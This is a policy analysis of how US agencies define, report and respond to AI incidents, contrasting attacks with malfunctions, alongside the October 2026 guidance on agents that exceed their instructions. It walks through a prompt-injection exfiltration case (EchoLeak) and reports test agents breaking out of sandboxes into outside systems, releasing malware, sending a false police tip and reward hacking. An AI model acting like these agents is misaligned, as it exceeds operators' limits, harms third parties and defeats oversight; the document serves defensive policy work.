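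The deadline fell during a federal government shutdown. None of the three agencies appears to have announced that it has complied, though the order did not require a public announcement and some of the procedures are classified.

Better evidence of AI vulnerability disclosure comes from CAISI, which is not one of the three agencies. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them to take over computer sessions the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI could do this because it works directly with developers, an arrangement that NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* presents as part of its work under the plan. The arrangement does not help a hospital that finds a flaw and does not know where to report it.

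The government's largest new sharing project is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July 2026 and that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run. AI tools are finding software flaws faster than people can check them, and several organizations may waste time on the same flaw. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle's staff collect the reports, remove duplicates, confirm which flaws are real and help decide which to fix first. They then disclose the flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University.

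These are flaws that AI has found, mostly in ordinary software. Some may be in programs that run AI agents, but the clearinghouse is not designed for weaknesses in what a model has learned. The clearinghouse also relies on volunteers, and its success will depend on whether companies trust it with their findings, according to GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*.

### Why the catalog of software flaws fits models poorly

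Security teams track software flaws using the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog. Each entry has a number, a description and a list of the affected products or versions. A hospital's security staff can scan their computers for those versions, install the fix and check that the flaw is gone.

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that the company Aim Security had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An attacker could send the user an email with instructions worded to get past Microsoft's filter. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, it would retrieve the email and follow the instructions. Copilot would put confidential information in the web address of an image, and the user's browser would send that information out when it tried to load the image, without the user clicking on anything.

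Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The catalog entry accurately describes a flaw in one product. But the repair did not make the underlying model immune to prompt injection, and another company's assistant could have the same weakness without a catalog entry.

It would be hard to write an entry for the underlying weakness. If another attacker rewords the email, it is unclear whether that is the same vulnerability or a new one. The list of affected products could include every assistant built on the model and copies that customers have trained further. The developer may also change the model without giving it a new version number, so customers cannot tell which version they have.

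The catalog also works best when a flaw is either fixed or not. A developer might reduce an attack's success rate from 3% to 0.5%, which is an improvement but not a fix. A more useful record for a model would include the type of attack, the exact model and settings tested, the number of attempts, the share that succeeded, and which protections around the model were on. Without those details, an operator can't tell whether a warning applies to its own system.

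### Who has to report an incident

No general federal law requires companies to report AI incidents. Some federal rules on cyber incidents can apply when AI is involved, and two states and the European Union have written rules for AI developers.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Is an attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA): reporting not yet in force | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organization, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after the organization reasonably believes the incident occurred; 24 hours after a payment | CISA | Usually, because the incident must occur "without lawful authority" |
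| California's SB 53: in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control of an advanced model that causes injury or death | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | No, except for incidents involving unauthorized access to a model |
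| New York's RAISE Act: in force from January 2027 | A safety incident involving an advanced model | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models: in force since August 2025 | A serious incident, including a malfunction that harms people's health or disrupts critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |

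Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but most of the law's duties depend on a rule that CISA has not yet published. The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and later targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 for a review that was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

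Until then, most companies report to CISA only if they want to. In November, CISA updated its form for these reports with more detailed questions about malware, hacking, insider threats and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). None of these categories describes an AI system that malfunctions on its own.

CIRCIA would cover some AI incidents. If another company's AI agent broke into a power company's network, the power company would probably have to report it, even if nobody had told the agent to break in, because the agent had no lawful authority to be there. CIRCIA would probably not apply if the power company's own forecasting model made a bad prediction and caused a blackout, though the blackout would harm the public more than the break-in.

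Other federal duties have similar limits. Defense contractors that handle sensitive information must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important enough to affect an investment decision.

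The state laws cover failures without an attacker, but California's has a high threshold for mandatory reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet that threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The California law, SB 53, generally requires a report only when an incident involves injury, death or evidence of a much greater risk of catastrophe, and a break-in at another company may involve none of these. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

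California may lower its threshold. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that included broader incident reporting and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Members of Congress have also proposed mandatory AI incident reports, but none of the bills has become law (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

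### The White House's changing position

By October 2026 the White House wanted more than the voluntary sharing it had proposed in the plan. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. It called this a national security duty but did not say how the government would check compliance or punish companies that failed to disclose incidents, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

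Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force. He said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting for AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force was created on 4 October and has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to send Trump its recommendations. Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, is designing the reporting process. NIST, the NSA and CISA have separately invited developers to report voluntarily when an agent exceeds its instructions.

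In November the task force focused more on incentives. Its members discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to make AI companies more willing to report serious ones, according to an unnamed official quoted by Bloomberg and cited in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

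On 3 December the task force met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI in September. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) do not include a date for the incident reporting process.

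### Voluntary or mandatory reports

The main argument for voluntary reporting is that people are more candid when they do not expect to be punished. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a useful report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. A lawyer suing the company would want the same information. If the law forces a company to report but does not protect it, its lawyers may send the government the shortest account that satisfies the rule.

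Aviation offers the best evidence that protection works. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and barely missed the mountain. The crew told United, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program for near misses the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the program in 1976. It removes names from the reports before publishing them. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in roughly two million reports.

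However, NASA warns that these reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many people chose not to report it. The same weakness affects any comparison between AI companies based on incident reports. Two developers that each send the government eight reports in a year would appear equally safe, even if one had reported 8 of its 10 incidents and the other 8 of its 40.

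In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the network of Hive, a ransomware group, and found that only about 20% of the group's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. CISA has also struggled to keep organizations sharing information voluntarily. Its automated system for exchanging threat indicators received 93% fewer of them in 2022 than in 2020, according to the DHS inspector general, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

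Mandatory reporting would produce more complete data, and a common form would make cases easier to compare, but the requirement would also place a greater burden on organizations and on CISA. About 316,000 organizations could fall under CIRCIA, according to an estimate in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026), and many already report to other agencies. During an attack, the people who write the report are often the same people who need to stop the attack. CISA would also need enough analysts to read the reports, which is a serious concern after its staffing cuts.

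In aviation, operators must immediately notify federal investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents, while the confidential program collects reports of smaller mistakes. AI incident reporting could be divided similarly. A legal duty to report serious incidents would be fairly easy to enforce, because a developer can hardly dispute that an incident occurred if its agent broke into another company. A duty to report near misses would be harder to enforce, because often only the developer knows about them, and it can decide that an event was too minor to count.

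GovAI, a research organization, would go further and require reports of near misses too, while testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases. These would help because an AI company's report usually has to pass through managers and lawyers with an interest in how the company looks. Aviation's confidential program mostly avoids this problem by letting pilots and controllers report to NASA as individuals.

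A strict reporting deadline does not help until the developer notices the incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered it in late September and told the police in early October. If California's 15-day rule had applied, the 15 days would have started in September, about two months after the false tip.

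## Whether the plan's wording covers failures without an attacker

The benefits assistant leaked 200 case files because an attacker had hidden an instruction in a letter. If it had emailed the same files to the wrong clinic by mistake, the claimants would still have lost their privacy, but it is unclear whether the White House wanted agencies to prepare for that kind of failure. Parts of the plan support a broad reading of "AI incident" that includes accidents, and other parts support a narrow one that includes only attacks.

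### The case for a broad reading

The White House gave the "proliferation of AI technologies" as its reason for planning ahead. As agencies and companies use more AI, more of it will fail, with or without attackers. The White House wanted to limit the effects on critical services "if systems fail", and in the next sentence it called such a failure an "eventuality". Neither sentence mentions an adversary, a threat or a vulnerability. One page earlier, under the critical infrastructure heading, the White House wrote of "AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats", so it could have limited this provision to security too. Lawyers often infer from such a contrast that the drafters left the limit out on purpose.

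Some wording under the other two headings also fits accidents. The plan says AI systems in safety-critical uses should detect "performance shifts" as well as alert operators to malicious activity. A model can get worse without an attack, such as when the weather changes or somebody replaces a sensor. The plan also says the government should protect the AI it relies on from "spurious or malicious inputs", and the word "spurious" would be unnecessary if the White House had meant only attacks. For example, a broken flow meter that reports zero all night produces a spurious input without an attacker.

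In the introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that the country must stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing its technology "as well as monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The words "as well as" separate these risks from those posed by malicious actors. But the introduction does not assign the monitoring to incident responders, and CAISI could do it through the model evaluations the plan recommends elsewhere.

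Early commentators described the incident response section in terms broad enough to include accidents. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the legal research group LawAI on the day the plan came out, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section as preparation for an "AI emergency". He listed cybersecurity for critical infrastructure as a separate highlight. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Nonnecke wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that new protocols would prepare government and industry for "AI failures before they happen". Neither discussed whether an incident needs an attacker. Informed readers evidently thought naturally of failures in general, but that is weak evidence of what the White House intended.

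### The case for a narrow reading

The recommended actions focus much more on cybersecurity than the paragraph that introduces them does. The White House wanted CISA to amend playbooks with "Cybersecurity" in their title and chief information security officers to do the consulting. It linked the sharing of AI vulnerabilities to an executive order on cybersecurity. NIST's action is the most general of the three, but its partners are still the AI and cybersecurity industries.

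The duty to consult AI officers and privacy officials adds people to a response but does not change what counts as an incident. A security chief who sees no sign of an attack might never start a response, so the AI officer would not be consulted.

The White House also wanted AI added to "existing incident response doctrine". For computer systems, that doctrine consists largely of NIST's guide and CISA's playbooks, and CISA excludes incidents that seem to result only from unintentional behavior. If CISA added AI to its playbook but kept the exclusion, the playbook still wouldn't cover the benefits assistant's mistake.

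Emergency managers use "incident" more broadly. The Department of Energy's glossary entry *Incident* first defines it as any unexpected occurrence, "natural or manmade", that requires a response to protect life or property, such as a nuclear accident, an aircraft accident or a flood. The entry then gives the cybersecurity definition. An AI failure that cut off a city's water would easily meet the emergency definition, and "existing doctrine" could refer to that tradition too. But this section of the plan gives emergency managers no task, and it involves DHS, their parent department, only to encourage the sharing of vulnerability information.

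The word "spurious" is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the White House may have used it to mean fake. The sentence before it is about "adversarial inputs", and both examples in that sentence are attacks.

The broad reading fits the section's purpose better, although the narrow one fits its actions. Both could be right if the White House wanted to limit AI failures of every kind and turned to cybersecurity teams because they already had procedures and on-call staff. A court is unlikely to settle the question because the plan is not binding. Its practical meaning depends on the definitions agencies use when they carry it out.

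### What federal law counts as an incident

Congress defined "incident" in section 3552(b)(2) of title 44 of the U.S. Code (*Definitions*, 2020) with two alternative tests, neither of which mentions an attacker. An occurrence is an incident if it actually or imminently endangers, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It is also an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

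Suppose a federal agency supplies water to several towns and asks an AI agent to list duplicate billing records. The agent's account also has permission to delete records. The agent deletes the duplicates, along with several hundred records that only looked like duplicates.

The deletion clearly harms the information. Congress defined integrity as protection against "improper information modification or destruction", and destruction can be improper without being malicious. It is harder to decide whether the agent had "lawful authority", a term Congress did not define in this section. One reasonable view is that it did, because the agency gave the account permission to delete. Another is that it did not, because the agency authorized only a list, just as a clerk with a key to the file room has no authority to shred the files.

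The question of authority also makes little sense for pure accidents, such as a disk failure that makes information unavailable. One could argue that the failure meets the test because nobody authorized it, but then every breakdown would be a cybersecurity incident, which is unlikely to be what Congress intended.

The policy test is easier to apply to the agent. If the agency has a security rule that AI agents may not delete records without a person's approval, the deletion is an incident because it breaks that rule, whatever the account's permissions. An attempt that the software blocks could also qualify as an imminent threat of a violation. But the same deletion might not be an incident at an agency without such a rule. An agency can cover its agents now by writing security rules on what they may not do, without waiting for Congress or CISA.

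A rule of this kind helps much less with wrong outputs. Suppose the water agency's forecasting model underestimates demand during a heat wave, and the control software shuts down a pump, leaving the towns without water. The model did its assigned task badly, but nobody tampered with any information and the control system is still running, so neither test clearly applies.

### Broader and narrower federal definitions

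NIST's incident response guide, by Nelson and colleagues, uses the statutory definition and covers only cybersecurity events. Its seven examples of incidents all involve an attacker. In one, an intruder steals credentials and uses them to shut down or destroy critical physical equipment. The guide therefore plainly applies if an intruder stops the water agency's pump, but probably not if a bad forecast does.

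NIST lists its control catalog, Special Publication 800-53, among the publications that use the statutory definition, but the catalog is broader in one place. Its control on incident handling, IR-4, has an optional enhancement on keeping essential work going during an incident. The discussion of that enhancement counts malfunctions caused by design or implementation errors as a class of incident, alongside attacks. The pump failure could qualify if the developers had trained the model on too few hot summers.

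That passage supports the broad reading by showing that federal incident response already included malfunctions before the plan. The support is limited, because the passage explains an optional measure and NIST cannot change a definition that Congress wrote.

NIST's glossary also includes a definition of "cyber incident" from the government's glossary for national security systems. It covers "actions taken through the use of an information system or network" that harm, or could harm, the system or the information in it. The definition applies whether or not the actions had lawful authority, so the deletion of the billing records would count. Two federal security offices could therefore classify the same event differently, each using an official definition.

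CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) has a narrower definition. As NIST quotes it, the definition keeps the authority test but leaves out the policy test, so an agency could not make it cover the agent's deletion by writing a better rule. It is wider than the statute's definition in one respect, because it also protects systems that the AI system enables or creates. Those might include the pump's control software, but the problem of lawful authority would remain.

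CISA also excluded AI safety risks, meaning risks to human life, health, property or the environment, from the playbook's scope. It told organizations to deal with those risks promptly under their own procedures. The playbook would therefore not cover a pump failure that left a hospital without water.

CISA wrote that playbook for voluntary information sharing six months before the plan came out, so it cannot establish what the White House meant. But it shows that CISA had considered the difference between security and safety and decided to handle only security. The White House wanted to amend separate playbooks, and CISA could choose a different scope for those.

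### NIST's two categories

NIST took up the question at its May 2026 workshop. M. S. Raunak and Peter Cihon of NIST quoted the plan's paragraph on incident response in full and then proposed two categories of AI incident.

| | AI cybersecurity incident | AI-induced incident |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI system | Object: someone compromises its security | Subject: its use or failure causes harm |
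| Working definition | The definition from CISA's 2025 playbook | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm |
| Examples | Prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft, tampering by way of a supplier | Help with building a bioweapon, false answers, failures in critical infrastructure |
| Proposed work | Update existing cybersecurity practices | Write recommendations, especially for harm to national security and public safety |

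The pump case falls under the second category, malfunctions, in which NIST included operational failures in high-stakes settings, with critical infrastructure as an example. NIST also included reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of unpaid bills might delete the bills, following its literal instructions without anyone having attacked it.

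Under the working definitions, an attack counts as soon as it imminently endangers an AI system, even if the defenders stop it, but a malfunction counts only once it has caused harm. If a technician notices the bad forecast and restarts the pump before anyone loses water, the event might not qualify, even though the same failure could recur in the next heat wave. NIST also suggested it might limit the category to certain harms, which could exclude something like the deleted billing records.

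A hijacked agent is attacked and then causes harm, so it could count as both a cybersecurity incident and an AI-induced one. NIST avoided counting it twice by defining AI-induced incidents as harm "aside from compromise of security properties". The hijacked benefits assistant therefore counts as a cybersecurity incident, even though its own actions caused the damage.

Misuse is harder to classify. NIST grouped it with malfunctions because a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan an attack may leave the chatbot's own security intact. Sean McGregor, who presented the AI Incident Database at the workshop, kept misuse separate from accidents because the harm is intentional. He also argued that misuse becomes a security matter once the developer has built safeguards against it. He would call it a security incident if a user got a hosted model to answer a request it was supposed to refuse. Commercial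 chatbots generally have such safeguards, so his approach would classify many cases of misuse as cybersecurity incidents.

Another NIST speaker, Nelson (2026), stayed closer to the narrow reading in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, which described several roles AI can play in an incident. AI can be the victim or target, which fits the definition in CISA's playbook. It can deceive people, for example by writing better phishing emails, which falls outside that definition. It can also make either side more powerful, for instance by running an attack or detecting an intruder. Every role involves an attacker or a defender, and none covers a model that fails on its own.

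Nelson, the lead author of the incident response guide, reminded the workshop that the guide is for cybersecurity incidents and the teams that handle them. His caution is reasonable, because a security team knows how to remove an intruder but may know very little about forecasting water demand. If NIST adds malfunctions to the guide, many of its readers will lack the skills to respond to them.

### What is settled and what NIST is still considering

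NIST's November 2026 report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, treats attacks and malfunctions separately. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A of its updated incident response guide for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a "possible Part B" for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Workshop participants also asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

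The phrase "may cause harm" could let Part B cover near misses, which the May working definition seems to leave out. But the phrase comes from MeriTalk's summary of a plan, and NIST has not yet written the text.

NIST's October 2026 practices with CISA and the NSA cover one kind of failure without an attacker: "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST counts these practices as progress on the plan's recommendation, so NIST evidently does not believe that an AI incident needs an attacker.

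CISA's participation is notable because its earlier AI playbook excluded safety. But the October practices are voluntary, do not amend the federal playbooks, and mainly concern the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. If an ordinary forecasting model, which is not such an agent, stops a pump, the statutory definition and the current edition of NIST's guide still apply, and the broader alternative remains a proposal.

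### Five cases under each definition

The differences are easiest to see if the water agency has five separate problems:

- **Poisoned model:** An outsider plants false readings in the training data of the agency's leak detector, which then misses leaks.
- **Hijacked agent:** A hidden instruction in an invoice makes the purchasing agent email customer records to a stranger.
- **Wrong output:** The forecasting model underestimates demand, and the control software shuts down a pump.
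- **Agent exceeding its task:** The billing agent deletes records when it should only have listed them.
- **Criminal misuse:** A fraudster uses a public chatbot to write fake water bills and emails them to customers.

| Definition | Poisoned model | Hijacked agent | Wrong output | Agent exceeding its task | Criminal misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, authority test | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Disputed | Not for the water agency |
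| Statute, policy test | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if a rule forbade it | Unclear |
| SP 800-53, discussion under IR-4 | Yes, as an attack | Yes, as an attack | Yes, if a design or implementation error caused it | Probably, as a malfunction | Probably not |
| CISA's 2025 playbook | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Disputed | No |
| NIST's 2026 categories | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | AI-induced | AI-induced, if it caused harm in scope | AI-induced, if it caused harm in scope |
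| Control incident, October 2026 | No | No | No | Yes, if significant | No |

These answers apply the wording to invented cases, and an agency's lawyers might disagree with some of them. Every general definition covers the poisoned model and the hijacked agent, so an agency does not need the broad reading to prepare for either. Only the two NIST categories together can cover all five cases, but NIST has not finished defining them.

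The last row is nearly the reverse of the others. As the National Law Review explains, the October practices treat anything an agent does because of a prompt injection as instructed, so the hijacked agent does not qualify under them. Parnes calls this a blind spot, but it is less serious than it sounds because ordinary cybersecurity definitions already cover such attacks. In practice, though, someone has to rule out a hidden instruction before they can be sure which definition applies.

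The fake water bills show a weakness in the policy test. Read literally, the test could make the emails an incident for the water agency because fraud violates the law, but it would also make the theft of a delivery truck a cybersecurity incident. The emails are more plausibly an incident for the company that runs the chatbot, because the fraudster probably broke its acceptable use policy. The water agency would still have to warn its customers.

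### How often no attacker is involved

The choice between the readings matters because accidents seem to be common. The best-known figure at the workshop comes from an analysis of 169 AI incidents by In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, and its partner BNH.AI. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that the incidents occurred between 1988 and 2021 and had all appeared in the public media. No attacker was involved in 95% of them, which leaves eight or nine attacks.

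The figure comes from news reports, which are a poor way to count attacks. A chatbot that insults customers will probably make the news, but a company may never find out that a competitor has copied its model. Brennen gives the period and the type of source, but no rule for choosing or classifying the cases. The data also end in 2021, before millions of people used chatbots and long before agents had access to email and databases. The share of attacks could be much higher today.

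Brennen's category of accidents is also very wide. It includes discrimination, user error, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and models that get worse because their data have changed. Many of these problems are serious but don't need an emergency response team. The 95% figure therefore does not mean that 95% of failures in critical services, the kind the White House had in mind, would happen without an attacker.

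In a 2026 forecast about agents inside organizations, Craig Porter, an analyst at the research company Gartner, said that violations of organizations' own policies would account for at least 80% of unauthorized AI transactions. According to TechTarget, he contrasted these violations with malicious attacks and included both employees who share too much information and AI that behaves in misguided ways. The forecast does not separate human mistakes from those of the AI. Porter also said that organizations have no shared definition of an AI incident, which makes any such percentage hard to check.

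Neither number is precise, but both make it hard to defend a response plan that begins only when someone finds an attacker. In-Q-Tel drew that conclusion for its own guidebook, which defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's "undesirable or unexpected behavior" causes immediate or potential harm to people or property, whether or not anyone intended it. All five of the water agency's cases could qualify, except perhaps the fake bills, because the chatbot may have behaved as its developer expected.

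### What depends on the answer

Suppose the pump stops and nobody knows why. Someone may have stolen a password or poisoned the model's training data, or the forecast may have been wrong. Cybersecurity staff would look for an intruder and might disconnect the control network, but engineers would rather keep it running so they could restart the pump and watch the pressure. Each team could make the other's work harder, so the agency has to decide beforehand who is in charge while the cause is unknown.

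Brennen warned that it may take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. She recommended that organizations write a short-term containment plan before they put any AI system into use, so staff know what to do with a failed system while the cause is being investigated. For the pump, the plan might be to switch to manual control and keep the model running on a separate computer, where investigators can study it without endangering the water supply.

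Her guidebook also recommends deciding in advance when to keep watching a system and when to intervene. A few more hours of watching might show what an intruder is after, but if the forecast is simply wrong, waiting that long would leave the towns without water for no benefit.

Attacks and malfunctions also require different evidence. Investigators tracing an intruder need login records, network traffic and copies of any malicious files, while those explaining a bad forecast need the model version, the sensor readings it received, the weather data and the shutdown command. An agency that prepares only for attacks may let the control software overwrite this second set. Brennen also recommends written procedures for reproducing a failure and for recording who has handled the affected systems and data. Those records would be useful in a criminal trial after an attack or in a dispute with the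 supplier after a malfunction.

The classification also determines who learns of the failure. If the water agency identifies a cybersecurity incident, it normally has an hour to tell CISA. If it decides that the model was simply wrong, no general federal rule requires it to report the failure as an AI incident. Some state laws require developers of advanced models to report failures that involve no attacker, but a small forecasting model would probably fall outside them. Health officials and the affected towns may hear about the lost water without learning that AI was involved. Another utility using the same model would then have no warning that its own pumps could stop.

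This gives an agency an incentive to call the failure a malfunction, since it can then avoid a report to CISA. In the first few hours, the agency may sincerely believe that the failure is a malfunction. If investigators find poisoned data three weeks later, the agency will have to reopen the case as an attack and work with whatever login records it still has.

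## Federal guidance for AI agents that exceed their instructions

The water agency's billing agent is invented, but AI developers disclosed real failures of the same kind in the summer and autumn of 2026. During tests, agents broke into other organizations' systems without being told to. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents.

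### What the agents reached and who found out

In July, OpenAI was testing how well a large group of agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had meant to keep them off the internet, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

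On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organizations during evaluations dating back to April. One model had also released a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of those systems belonged to a security vendor. Parnes reports that Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and the software around the models. After a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, the test machines were connected to the internet, although the models had been led to believe they were in an offline simulation.

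OpenAI's agents also breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the government agency that runs the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told Australia 84 days later. Parnes reports the delay but doesn't say what the agents saw or changed, so it is hard to judge how serious the breach was.

AI agents also targeted American agencies, reaching online forms at the State Department. Three months after the Hugging Face attack, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly responded with general advice to developers.

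Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which agents took unauthorized actions during training or evaluation. About half reached an outside party. Parnes, by his own tally, puts the true number at more than 80. Such incidents are rare compared with the number of tests. According to the news site Lebanon24, one developer reported six in about 141,000 evaluations, or more than 40 per million.

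### What counts as a control incident

In March 2026, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the federal definitions of an incident do not fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

The October document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, gives this kind of event a name. The NSA lists it among its cybersecurity publications. An "SI control incident" has three elements:

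- One or more AI agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agents to take them, which is what "uninstructed" means.
- The actions compromise limits that the operator set to define the task or to keep people in control.

The limits may be explicit or implicit. If an operator asks an agent to test a copy of a payroll system, the agent would exceed its task by changing real salaries, even if the operator never mentioned the real system. An agent can also exceed its limits without hacking; the National Law Review reports that the agencies' examples include moving physical equipment in unauthorized ways, contacting outsiders and making unauthorized payments.

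A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the agent tried to change the real salaries and the payroll software blocked the change, that would probably be a near-miss. Because it covers near-misses, the October document is more useful for prevention than NIST's working category of AI-induced incidents, which requires harm.

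The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but said the practices may also suit organizations that use agents in their daily work. CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Developers sometimes remove safeguards to measure what a model could do without them, so an escape from such a test can be more dangerous than a failure of the public version.

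NIST drew on its existing guide and on CAISI's experience testing advanced models securely to write the document, which it counts as progress on the plan's incident response recommendation. A task group in NIST's AI consortium that works on monitoring and containing agents also gave feedback, according to ExecutiveGov.

### Applying the definition

| Event | Limit the agents crossed | Who directed the action | Control incident? |
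|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI meant to isolate the test | Nobody, as far as is known | Yes |
| Breaches disclosed by Anthropic | The test was meant to be an offline simulation | Possibly Anthropic, if an agent attacked its assigned target | Probably, depending on each agent's task |
| Medicare portal | The portal was outside the intended test | Nobody, as far as is known | Yes, if the actions were significant |
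| Benefits assistant (invented) | Case files were confidential | The attacker who hid an instruction in the letter | No |

The Hugging Face attack is the clearest case. According to Lebanon24, OpenAI researchers attributed the agents' behavior to training that had rewarded it. The definition depends on whether anyone directed the action, and a developer that accidentally rewards bad behavior has not ordered an attack on another company, even if training is considered a form of instruction.

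The Anthropic breaches are harder to classify. If an agent attacked the exact target in its task and believed it to be simulated, it arguably did as Anthropic asked, and the mistake was Anthropic's. If the agent chose another target on its own, it acted without instruction. Anthropic's errors would not rule out a control incident, because the agencies' examples of such incidents include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error. Investigators would have to read what each agent was told and what it did next.

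These events are ordinary intrusions for the organizations whose systems the agents entered, so a single event can be both a control incident for the developer and a cybersecurity incident for the victim.

The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor because an attacker chose them. The agencies wanted to isolate cases in which the agent itself departed from its task. The distinction is sensible because the remedies differ. Responders to a prompt injection have to find the hostile text, warn others and perhaps look for the attacker, while the developer of an agent involved in a control incident has to find out what in the training or the test led to the behavior and tighten the limits on the agent. Counting both together would also make it harder to tell whether agents were becoming more likely to exceed their instructions.

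Some events will include both instructed and uninstructed actions. Suppose an attacker's hidden instruction makes an agent email a file, and the agent then deletes the log of what it sent, though the attacker had not requested the deletion. On a plain reading, the email is an instructed action and the deletion may not be.

### Ten practices in five phases

| Phase | Practices | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
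| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Restrict agents' access, assess the risks and rehearse the response |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Watch for unexpected activity and test the monitoring |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserve and analyze evidence, and stop the activity |
| Recover | 7 | Verify and strengthen the controls before restarting |
| Report | 8, 9 and 10 | Inform affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

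The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their controls. An agent should therefore have only the access its task requires, and the developer should be able to block or stop it quickly. Senior leaders should approve the remaining risk before a training run or evaluation begins, though one risk assessment can cover several runs. Outside auditors should check the controls and monitoring.

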